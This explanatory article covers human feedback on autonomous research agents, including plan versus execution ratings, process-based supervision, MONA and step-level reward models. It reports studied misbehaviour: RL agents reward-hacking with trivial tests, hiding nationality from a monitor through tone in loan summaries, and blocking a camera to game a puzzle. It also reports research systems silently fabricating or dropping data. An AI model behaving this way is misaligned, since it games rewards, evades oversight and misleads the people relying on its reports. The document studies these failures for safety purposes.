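# Human feedback on the plans and on the execution of autonomous research agents

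## What is the difference between rating a plan and rating its execution?

A research agent is an AI system that investigates a question over many steps, choosing what to search for, which pages to open or which experiment to run, and when to stop and write up the result. Developers build these agents on large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots) and connect them to tools such as a search engine, a page reader or a programming environment. People give feedback on an agent's work either to correct a run in progress or to supply data for training a better agent. They can rate the finished report, the plan, meaning the high-level steps the agent chose and their order, or the execution, meaning how well the agent carried out each step. A bad report can result from a bad plan or bad execution, and a rating of the report alone doesn't show which one to fix.

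### What the agent does and what it leaves behind

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent to three possible actions: submit a search query, fetch a web page, or stop. At step $t$, the model chooses the next action based on the history $h_t = (q, o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$, which contains the question $q$, everything the tools have returned so far (the observations $o$), and every earlier action $a$. Once it stops, it writes a report from the documents it has gathered. Agents that write code or run experiments have more tools but follow the same loop.

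The trajectory is the full record of that loop in order: the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the tool results. It is long. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check 20 trajectories containing about 8,800 separate claims, actions and sub-questions, or about 440 per trajectory. Parts of the trajectory may also be missing. They could not score the plans of Grok, one of the commercial agents they tested, because its web interface does not show the planning stage.

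### How a preference becomes a training signal

The standard way to collect human feedback on language models is to show a rater two finished outputs for the same request and ask which is better. The rater's choice is called an output-level preference because the rater doesn't judge how either output was produced.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes what happens next in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow requests. They collect preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives each output a single number as its score. Then they use the reward model to score new outputs from the first model, and adjust the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

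The Bradley-Terry model links the rater's choice to the score. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices raters made. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

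A research agent is given a research question and produces a report. The report gets a single score, so a clever search that found a key source receives the same credit as a careless reading that spoiled the conclusion. In *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey of how people and agents work together, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that preferences between whole outputs are simple to collect but make credit assignment difficult in complex tasks. Credit assignment means working out which parts of a long effort deserve the praise or the blame. The main alternative is process supervision, or training on signals about the individual steps.

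### One question, four kinds of run

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a drug reduces how many days people have migraines. One fault in the plan would be searching only published papers, which would miss any trial whose results never reached a journal. One fault in the execution would be misreading a results table, for example by mistaking the placebo column for the drug column.

The plan fault is realistic. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a narrative review, recounts an expert's findings on gabapentin as a migraine treatment. All three trials had negative results on the primary outcome, the measure a trial names as its main test. One trial remained unpublished. Another was published in full, seemingly with a redefined primary outcome that showed a benefit in a subgroup of patients. For the third, the investigators presented positive preliminary results. An agent that searched only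 the published literature, and read it without error, could easily have reported that the drug works.

An example with invented but plausible numbers illustrates how much information a single rating of the report loses. Suppose plans are sound 70% of the time and executions 60% of the time, independently, and a report is good only when both are sound.

| Plan | Execution | The migraine run | Share of all runs | Share of bad reports |
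|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Searches journals and trial registers, reads every table correctly | 42% | none |
| Faulty | Sound | Searches journals only, reads every table correctly | 18% | 31% |
| Sound | Faulty | Finds all the trials, then misreads a table | 28% | 48% |
| Faulty | Faulty | Searches journals only and misreads a table | 12% | 21% |

Good reports make up 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of runs, so 58% are bad. A faulty plan with sound execution occurs in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of runs, which is 31% of the bad reports (18/58). The other shares are calculated the same way.

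A developer who responds to bad ratings by perfecting the agent's plans would therefore fix 31% of the bad reports. Perfecting execution would fix 48%, and the rest need both. Raters who give a single verdict also mark down good work. Later errors lead to a bad report for 40% of sound plans, and a wrong plan does so for 30% of sound executions. Comparing two reports instead of grading one does not help much. In 51% of randomly chosen pairs, the reports are both good or both bad, so the rater has to choose based on something else, such as style, length or how bad each one is.

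Both assumptions are too simple. Hard questions probably cause planning and execution faults in the same run, which would make the double failure more common than 21%. A faulty run can also reach the right answer. In the gabapentin case, an agent that found only the published trial and then misread its positive result as null would have reached the correct conclusion, and a rater who checked only the conclusion would have rewarded the worst run in the table. Yu and colleagues note more generally that a correct response may not come from a valid reasoning process.

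### Do real agents fail in both ways?

An agent can plan well and execute poorly, at least on hard questions. Zhan and colleagues ran six research agents, five of them commercial products of the 2025 generation, on 100 tasks. In planning, the agents left 4% to 28% of the restrictions in the user's question unaddressed (excluding Grok, whose plans were hidden). In execution, 10% to 15% of the agents' claims had no support in the evidence they had retrieved, and a further 7% to 21% cited documents that did not support them. OpenAI's agent did best on the user's restrictions but had one of the two highest rates of unsupported claims, a difference that a single score would have obscured. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the tasks were selected to provoke errors.

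The final write-up can conceal such faults even from an attentive reader. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from hypothesis to finished paper. Both systems sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper. Luo and colleagues then had an LLM audit the work for methodological flaws. It classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Human readers might do better or worse than the LLM, but no reader can spot a dropped dataset from a paper that never mentions it.

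### Where the plan stops and the execution starts

Raters can usually tell a plan fault from an execution fault by asking whether it would remain if the agent had carried out every listed step perfectly. A plan to search only journals would still fall short, so the fault is in the plan. Misreading a table is an execution fault because perfect execution would have avoided it.

Whether a mistake counts as a fault in the plan or in its execution depends on how detailed the list of steps is. "Search the trial registers" may be a single line in the migraine plan, but to carry it out the agent has to make a smaller plan, choosing registers, wording its queries and deciding how many results to open. Suppose it searches under the drug's brand name and misses trials listed under the chemical name. Someone rating the top-level list would call this poor execution of a good step, while someone rating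 only the search would call it a bad plan carried out faithfully.

Published frameworks separate planning from execution at different points. For example, Zhan and colleagues count the wording of search queries as planning, while *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of autonomous research agents, treats it as a separate stage that starts from the plan's sub-goals. The agent in *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research inside companies, has two layers of planning, one for the areas to investigate and another for the actions within them.

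Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, go further and treat even the choice of the next tool call as planning. They test this separately from writing a complete plan in advance, and scores on the two can differ widely. GPT-4o, an older model, chose correct next steps in 58% of cases but produced a correct complete plan in only 20%. For GPT-5 the figures were 77% and 75%. The two tests used different items, but Sun and colleagues also found a gap when they compared both kinds of planning on the same 300 samples. An agent can therefore be good at one kind of planning and poor at the other, so a rating form needs to specify which kind is being rated.

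Plans also change during the run. The *DRBench* agent generates new actions to cover gaps in what it has found. An agent researching migraine might start by searching only journals, then find a reference to an unpublished trial and add a register search. The path it took would be sound even though its opening plan was faulty. Raters who see only the opening plan will disagree with raters who see the whole trajectory, although both groups will have correctly judged what they saw.

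An agent also may not follow the plan it declares. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view. A rule-based checker tested whether the agent had completed the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Their headline figure is that only 22–45% of runs on three benchmarks passed this check. Results for individual models and benchmarks ranged from 12% for one model on software repair to 68% for another on a fourth benchmark, of web tasks. Agents followed longer plans less often.

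Some of those departures may have been sensible repairs of a poor plan, which the checker would still count as breaks. But when Oota and colleagues replaced the generic step-by-step loop with control programs built for each type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. This suggests that many departures were lapses, but doesn't prove it, because some of the control programs also revised the plan or tried several plans and kept the best result. None of the four benchmarks involved research. Even so, approving a research agent's plan doesn't establish that the agent followed it, so someone still has to check what it did.

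### Where people can give feedback

How much of the plan and its execution a person can judge depends on when the system accepts their feedback. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study scientists and their agents as a single system. They sort 19 research agents by the main point at which human feedback enters. Using terms from Zou and colleagues, they describe the feedback by its type (an assessment, an edit or fix, or guidance), its granularity (one judgement on the whole or comments on particular steps) and its timing (before, during or after the run).

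Seven of the 19 take feedback mainly on the finished artifact. A person sets the question, the agent does everything else, and the person assesses the result. In all seven, the assessment is coarse and comes only after the work is done, so all of the migraine arithmetic applies to it.

Four systems pause at the end of a phase, such as the literature review or the experiments. Google's Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses, lets scientists steer between rounds. Denario keeps the inputs and outputs of each phase in editable text files, so a scientist can correct an intermediate result before the run resumes. A migraine agent that paused this way would stop after listing its trials. A reader who knew the field could then notice, before the agent read any tables, that every trial came from a journal.

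In another four, the agent proposes a research plan and a person criticises or approves it before the agent proceeds. Organa, a robotic chemistry assistant, takes criticism of the plan before execution, while MAPPS requests approval step by step. Feedback given before the run is about the plan alone, but raters have to predict how the plan will turn out. It also cannot prevent errors during execution, such as the misread table.

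The remaining four systems let people interrupt at any time. This gives them the most control and lets them correct a plan or a step when a fault appears. For example, FreePhDLabor saves a person's correction to the agent's lasting memory during a run. The counts cover a representative set of systems, not all of them, and several accept feedback at more than one point. Much of this feedback is used only in the current run, but it becomes training data if someone stores it with the part of the trajectory it refers to and trains on it.

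Interruption requires either a person to watch the whole run or the agent to recognise when to ask. Emami and colleagues tried the second option by giving an agent built on GPT-5-mini a tool for asking the user questions and encouraging it to use the tool. It asked one question over ten research tasks. When they required a question before every action, it asked 92, and its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.39 for an agent without the tool. However, the agent received only an automatic message to continue in reply to each question, so the lower score doesn't show how a knowledgeable person's replies would have affected its performance.

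## Why judge the steps instead of the result?

Someone who asks an agent whether a drug prevents migraines usually can't check the answer without already knowing it, but they can check whether the agent searched the trial registers and read the tables correctly. In 2022 Ought, the group that built the research assistant Elicit, used this difference to argue that developers should train AI systems in general on judgements of their steps rather than on scores for their results.

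### Ought's case for supervising the process

Ought places AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, people split the task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust everything at once to raise a score on the final result, and the parts need not make sense on their own. For example, an outcome-based question-answering system could be one model trained to turn questions straight into answers. A process-based version could use separate models to write search queries, pull out relevant passages and summarise them, each trained on human examples or feedback. WebGPT, an early system that answered questions by searching the web, falls in between because it worked through searches and passages but learned its search strategies from ratings of the final answers.

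People already trust much work because of its process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its parts and deployment plan were well understood, although nobody had results from similar telescopes. Ought gives the example of a person researching whether to take iron supplements. They clarify the question, search for papers, and keep only randomised trials (or analyses that pool them) that studied similar people and have an acceptable risk of bias. Then they combine the remaining results, or broaden the question and search again if there are none. A supervisor can judge each of these steps without knowing whether iron helps.

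Judging steps matters most when outcomes arrive too late to train on, or never arrive. Ought's examples are government policy, AI safety research, and forecasts over several decades, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine. Training on outcomes works best when results come back quickly, such as when a system tries to keep people watching videos or to persuade them in a short conversation. Ought worried that AI would improve faster at persuasion than at helping people work out what is true.

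This shows that outcome supervision is impractical for such tasks, but it doesn't show that step supervision leads to correct answers. If nobody ever learns the true answer, nobody can confirm that the approved steps lead to it. Developers can partly address this problem by testing the same procedure on questions with known answers. For example, they can give an agent only the evidence on a drug that was available before a large trial settled the question.

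Ought's other reason is that agents can game a measure of outcomes. Rating a report rewards whatever makes it seem good, so an agent could raise its ratings by finding the missing migraine trial, or by writing more confidently and leaving out a trial that conflicts with its conclusion. As systems become more capable, Ought expects them to use whichever method is easier, even tampering with sensors and corrupting institutions. The research systems that Luo and colleagues examined already left out data without saying so in the paper, though this could have been an error.

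Ought also claimed that each approach becomes hard to leave once developers have adopted it, especially the outcome-based one. A developer with a process-based system can almost always improve any single metric by training all the parts together on it, but the parts then drift from their original roles. A query-writing model might start writing strings that no person would type but that help the passage-finding model, and a supervisor could no longer judge the queries on their own. To illustrate how a process-based system could also become hard to leave, Ought imagined one with an evaluating component that rejects any change that would blur the parts' roles.

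A commenter on the forum version of Ought's post doubted this, because the people who maintain such a system would face strong pressure to train for the final score and have little reason to add the rule. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to survive because of cost, since one general vision model can serve many robots. Ought itself conceded that the pressure towards process-based systems was weaker.

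### Foresight and hindsight

A supervisor can judge a step before or after seeing its result. Ought illustrates the difference with an AI adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns to recommend the hires and product launches that look good in hindsight because they made money, while a process-based adviser learns to recommend whatever a careful supervisor, using AI tools to think it through, would approve in advance. A developer could also combine the two by taking several options that look equally good in advance and using a model that predicts profits to choose among them.

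Foresight and hindsight can lead to different judgements of a step when luck affects its result. Suppose the migraine agent searches a trial register and finds nothing new. In foresight the search was right, because there could easily have been an unpublished trial. In hindsight it wasted a step, and an agent trained on hindsight judgements of a few such cases would search registers less. Over thousands of runs the luck averages out, and hindsight then has an advantage. It can reveal that register searches are useful more or less often than the supervisor thought, whereas judgements made in foresight reflect only what the supervisor already believes.

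People can judge steps in foresight or in hindsight. Someone who reads a finished trajectory and marks step 3 as a mistake because step 9 failed is judging in hindsight. A developer who scores a step by letting the agent finish the task from there many times and counting the successes is also judging in hindsight. Ought's argument about gaming applies fully only to foresight, because judgments in hindsight again depend on a measure of the outcome.

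### What if the supervisor can't tell?

Judging steps by foresight is demanding for the supervisor. Suppose that forty steps into a run, the migraine agent proposes to email a trial's investigators and ask when they chose their primary outcome. This is an excellent step if the journal article and the register entry name different outcomes, but a supervisor who sees only the step can't distinguish it from many other reasonable-sounding emails. To reward the useful one, the supervisor needs most of the context that the agent has built up, and in the extreme case has to redo the project. Exploratory steps are especially hard to approve in advance, since their value depends on what the agent finds and does next.

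Defenders of step supervision answer that judging a plan is easier than producing one. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) develop foresight judgement into a training method. They add that supervisors can put great effort into a judgement during training, and could even commission a research project about one step. The agent can also explain why it proposes the step. A supervisor who mistakenly approves a useless search can read the trajectory so far and approve a better search next, which leaves the agent somewhat inefficient but still useful. These replies suit quick, reversible steps such as searches. They are weaker for a laboratory experiment, where one wrong approval can use up weeks, and people do misjudge plans, as a later section describes.

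Asking the agent for explanations creates a problem because training rewards the steps that supervisors approve. It therefore rewards persuasive explanations as well as good ones, and false explanations when supervisors can't check them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that approving single steps can also reward long-term deception. Filan (2025) raised Ngo's example in an interview with David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers. In the example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and a reader approves it because they imagine the rest and expect to like it. If the reader doesn't foresee that the book will be propaganda, their approval rewards the AI for starting to write it.

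Lindner had already accepted in the interview that a superhuman system might find ways to make a bad strategy look good. But he argued that the strategy would have to look at least as good as an honest plan, while the schemes agents find by default will probably look odd to people. He also argued that an agent has fewer ways to trick a supervisor in one step than in ten. This is a fair point against judging only the finished report, which gives the agent the whole run to mislead the reader.

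Readable steps can also give a false sense of control. A supervisor who approves "search the registers" doesn't see the computation behind the proposal, and an agent may do a lot of reasoning between proposals. Ought's answer is to limit how much each component can compute unseen, which would probably make the agent worse at hard problems. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a model could also pick up a long-term goal that happens to earn approval during training and leads to different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Their method removes a reward for long-term schemes, but it can't guarantee that a model won't pursue them.

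Finally, an agent that may take only the steps a person understands will miss some discoveries. When the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, its "Move 37" looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues agree that their method would have had great difficulty finding it. But Go has a perfect measure of success, so a strange move that wins is still good. Most research has no such measure, so when a strange step scores well, people can't always tell whether it is a discovery or exploits a flaw in the scoring.

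Under foresight supervision, an agent can also propose steps that its supervisor would never have thought of, as long as the supervisor can see their value. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised case, where the approval for a step equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. The trained agent then earns at least as much as the expert.

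### How MONA works

In MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), an overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one, judges how useful each step seems for the rest of the task. Training teaches the agent to maximise that judgement one step at a time, so all the foresight comes from the overseer.

In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. At step $t$, in situation $s_t$, it favours the action $a_t$ that maximises

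$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the reward for this step. The second is the reward the agent can expect from all later steps up to the last one, $T$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA removes the second term and puts the overseer's approval, $r^A$, in its place:

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

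Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward, which is often zero until the agent finishes the task. The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the step.

Judging the steps is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and a multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might weaken a check early in the run and benefit from the weak check later. Ordinary RL passes the later reward back to the earlier step, whereas MONA rewards the earlier step only according to the overseer's judgment of it at the time.

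MONA also differs from the usual form of process supervision, in which developers reward each step but still add up the rewards over the run. The agent then learns to take steps that look good and also set up a high score later. The next section covers the separate question of whether step labels make models more accurate.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three small environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

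In a programming task, a small Google language model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored whether the tests were correct, but had no instruction to score how much of the problem they covered. This score counted for a tenth as much as the share of tests the code passed. To see what each method rewards, suppose that thorough tests score 1.0 and the code passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.9 and the code passes them all. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out some small penalties.)

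| Tests the agent writes | Test score × 0.1 | Code score | Reward for writing them, ordinary RL | Reward for writing them, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary RL favours trivial tests while MONA favours thorough ones, and the real agents behaved accordingly. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent handled a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and writing code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the agents never saw. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the model was already too good at such problems to improve and the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer.

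The overseer's preferences may explain part of this result. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are correct too, so an overseer who scored only correctness would give the agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the scoring model was told to check correctness but probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests. He called this somewhat intentional, since the model was meant to stand in for people who judge imperfectly but find repetitive tests odd. The team had not tried a scorer that rewarded correctness alone. MONA therefore seems to need an overseer who slightly prefers the honest step, but the overseer does not need to be able to recognise the scheme.

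The second environment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. The agent summarised a loan application and then decided from its summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was +1 for matching that decision and −1 otherwise, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

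Ordinary RL exceeded this limit with almost no penalties from the monitor. The agent had learned to signal nationality through tone, writing gloomier summaries for applicants it would later reject. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. MONA scored roughly 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score. The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hidden signalling, which also appeared when the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality. A research agent that takes notes on papers and later draws conclusions from them could slant its notes in a similar way, but none of the three environments involved research.

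The third environment was a grid puzzle that allowed longer runs. The agent was meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the episode. It could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the final rates from the team's released data. Agents trained with ordinary RL hacked the task 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while those trained with MONA did so 0.0% and 99.9% of the time, respectively. But this overseer was perfect, because its approval came from a calculation that already contained the intended solution. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval noisier, the agent had to optimise over more steps to perform well, though it could still do so without hacking.

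The team designed these environments to bring out hacking. In another environment, where agents could collude in a series of auctions, agents trained with ordinary RL explored collusion but never settled on it, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

### The price of foresight

MONA's benefit disappears if the approval depends on observed results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen model make a decision from each summary and using the decision's score as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone. They recommend that the overseer predict how useful a step will be without observing what the agent does next. The more the approval depends on results, the more reward the agent can earn and the more hacks it can find, and if the overseer plays out the whole run and uses the total reward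 as the approval, the method becomes ordinary RL.

However, MONA gives up a benefit of hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters a simulated outcome before they judge, which should reduce the reward for telling people what they like to hear. Telling people what they like to hear is a hack within a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent such hacks. In the programming task, agents sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to every test, and it took a penalty on long code to discourage this.

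Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a research agent, approving "analyse the trial data" as a single step would leave plenty of room for reward hacking, while approving each line of code would require a great many judgements. They expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary RL, almost by definition. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, preferring better monitoring, and presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

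Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid puzzle with a learned one. Two simple models estimated how likely a step was to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the estimates. In the best run, the agent showed no hacking but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Training also lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once.

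Heath also considers how an overseer's criteria for approval would affect automated science. Approving experiments because they reach statistical significance would reward an agent for stopping data collection at a lucky moment or rewriting its hypothesis to fit the data. But an overseer who approves only what a preregistered plan allows might prevent the agent from discovering anything.

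## Does feedback on steps teach a model more than feedback on results?

MONA uses judgements of steps to keep an agent from gaming its reward. Most of the evidence on whether such judgements also make a model more accurate comes from mathematics. On maths problems, reward models trained on step labels have picked out correct solutions more often than those trained on final answers, when raters labelled enough steps. Later theory shows that a model can sometimes learn nearly as much from results alone, but only under conditions that research agents mostly don't meet.

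### How a model learns to score steps

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution or a trajectory. To train one, developers have a language model write solutions with one step per line, and raters label each step correct or incorrect. The reward model reads the solution and predicts, after each step, the probability $p_i$ that the step is correct. Training then lowers a classification loss, which adds up over the $n$ steps:

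$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the rater labelled step $i$ correct and 0 if not. The lower the probability the model gave to the rater's label, the more the step adds to the loss. An outcome reward model can use the same loss, but it is trained only on whether the final answer was right, so every step in a solution gets the same label.

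Suppose a process reward model scores four steps of a migraine run: 0.95 for searching journals, 0.90 for searching trial registers, 0.60 for reading the results tables and 0.95 for drawing the conclusion. The low score suggests that the fault is probably in how the agent read the tables. If a rater then labels that step incorrect, the label adds −ln(1 − 0.60) = 0.92 to the loss. If the rater labels it correct, the label adds −ln 0.60 = 0.51.

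To compare whole runs, developers combine the step scores. Multiplying them gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.49, an estimate of the chance that every step is correct. Taking the minimum gives 0.60, which judges the run by its weakest step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried both rules on competition mathematics and found little difference, with the product picking a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%. However, the product penalizes longer solutions. Five steps at 0.90 each give 0.59, while twenty steps at 0.97 each give only 0.54.

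Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards for steps, but a sum can favour work that is mostly right and still useless. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct in only 37% of runs. It is also difficult to train on the product of the steps' success rates, which is the chance that every step is correct. When each of the 100 steps is correct 95% of the time, improving one step hardly changes that chance, so the model gets almost no signal. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and moving towards the product as the model improves. Neither rule suits research well, because an unnecessary search wastes a little time while a misread table can overturn the conclusion.

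### Right answers for wrong reasons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often raters found at least one wrong step in the solution.

One version of the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people, which supervises every step. Another version wrote its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

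| What the model trained on | What chose the answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Full human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

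The version trained on final answers gave almost as few wrong answers as the imitating version, and it needed only one to four tokens (words or parts of words) of human supervision per problem instead of hundreds. But its reasoning was much worse. One of its solutions gives the correct number of face masks a character uses in two days but includes the line "there are 2 days in a day".

Sound reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to withhold. When the models could decline the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, wrong answers fell to about a fifth for the imitating version and about a third for the version trained on final answers. This would matter for a research agent that can report that the evidence is insufficient.

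The choice of reward model made less difference. With the imitating version, the process reward model beat the outcome reward model by less than a percentage point on both measures, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between raters about reasoning errors. One reason is that the outcome reward model had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other domains, an agent can also improve the measured result by gaming the measure.

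The process reward model also had few step labels to learn from, because raters marked the first major mistake in only 1,560 solutions. Its training started from the finished outcome reward model, so it learned from both step and outcome labels. The experiment therefore couldn't show how well step labels work alone or in large numbers.

### Choosing among many solutions

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems and trained reward models from GPT-4. For each of 500 test problems, another model wrote 1,860 solutions, each reward model picked one, and a program checked its final answer.

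The process reward model scored 78.2%, clearly better than the outcome reward model, which did only slightly better than a majority vote. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On more than 200 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

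However, the reward models had been trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many, sampled at random, while the raters had mostly labelled wrong solutions that earlier process reward models scored highly. A matched set of human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of the raters and trained much smaller reward models on identical solutions. Some were trained on the large model's label for each step up to the first mistake, some only on whether the large model had detected a mistake anywhere in the solution, and the rest only on whether the final answer was right.

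Training on step labels gave the best results at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Training on verdicts on the whole solution came second, noticeably ahead of training on answer checks.

The size of the advantage depends on the outcome baseline. An answer check labels a solution correct if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is faulty. Step labels beat answer checks partly because they exclude such solutions and partly because they show where the mistake is. The large model's labels for whole solutions also exclude solutions with faulty reasoning, so comparing them with its step labels isolates the value of knowing where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues consider this the more relevant comparison, but invite readers to draw their own conclusions.

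Both advantages probably matter for research. A conclusion such as "the drug doesn't work" can easily be right by luck, as in the gabapentin example, so outcome labels would reward some bad runs. Without an answer key, a rater can only reach a reliable verdict on the whole run by checking its steps. Lightman and colleagues point out that this amounts to finding the first mistake. A rater who has found it could record its location with almost no extra work, but a simple preference between two reports leaves that information out.

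Knowing where the mistake is helps most on hard problems, because nearly every solution to them contains one. As a hypothetical example, if 95% of solutions fail, learning that a solution failed provides about 0.07 bits of information (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds). Learning which of ten equally likely steps failed first provides another 3.3 bits.

Lightman and colleagues believe that the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage for step labels. In Lightman and colleagues' results, a small set of step labels works about as well as a large set of outcome labels, and larger sets of step labels work better. The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different base models and problems of different difficulty. The matched experiment may also overstate the advantage of step labels, since one model's labels are probably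 more consistent than those of many people.

Lightman and colleagues also didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is about selecting finished solutions. Developers can generate 1,860 short calculations per question, but could hardly generate 1,860 research runs. When Uesato and colleagues used reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, 12.7% of its answers were wrong with the outcome reward model and 12.9% with the process reward model.

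### Can results alone be enough?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) argues that results contain more information about steps than they seem to. Suppose an agent makes two choices in each run and a perfect judge gives the run one total score.

| | Reads tables carefully | Reads tables carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| Searches registers and journals | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Searches journals only | 0.5 | 0.2 |

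Nobody has labelled a step, but we can infer from the totals that searching the registers adds 0.4 and reading carefully adds 0.3. Jia and colleagues do this on a large scale by fitting a reward function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up as closely as possible to each run's total. They then train the agent as if someone had supplied those rewards.

Their main theorem limits how wrong the fitted rewards can be. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of an agent that follows policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing each action), and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

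$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}, \qquad C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of scored runs and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures how well the data cover the new agent's behaviour by comparing how often the new agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the agent that produced the data, did. If the new agent searches a particular register in 50% of its runs and the old one did in 1%, $C$ is at least 50, and the bound requires at least 50 times as much data as it would if $C$ were 1.

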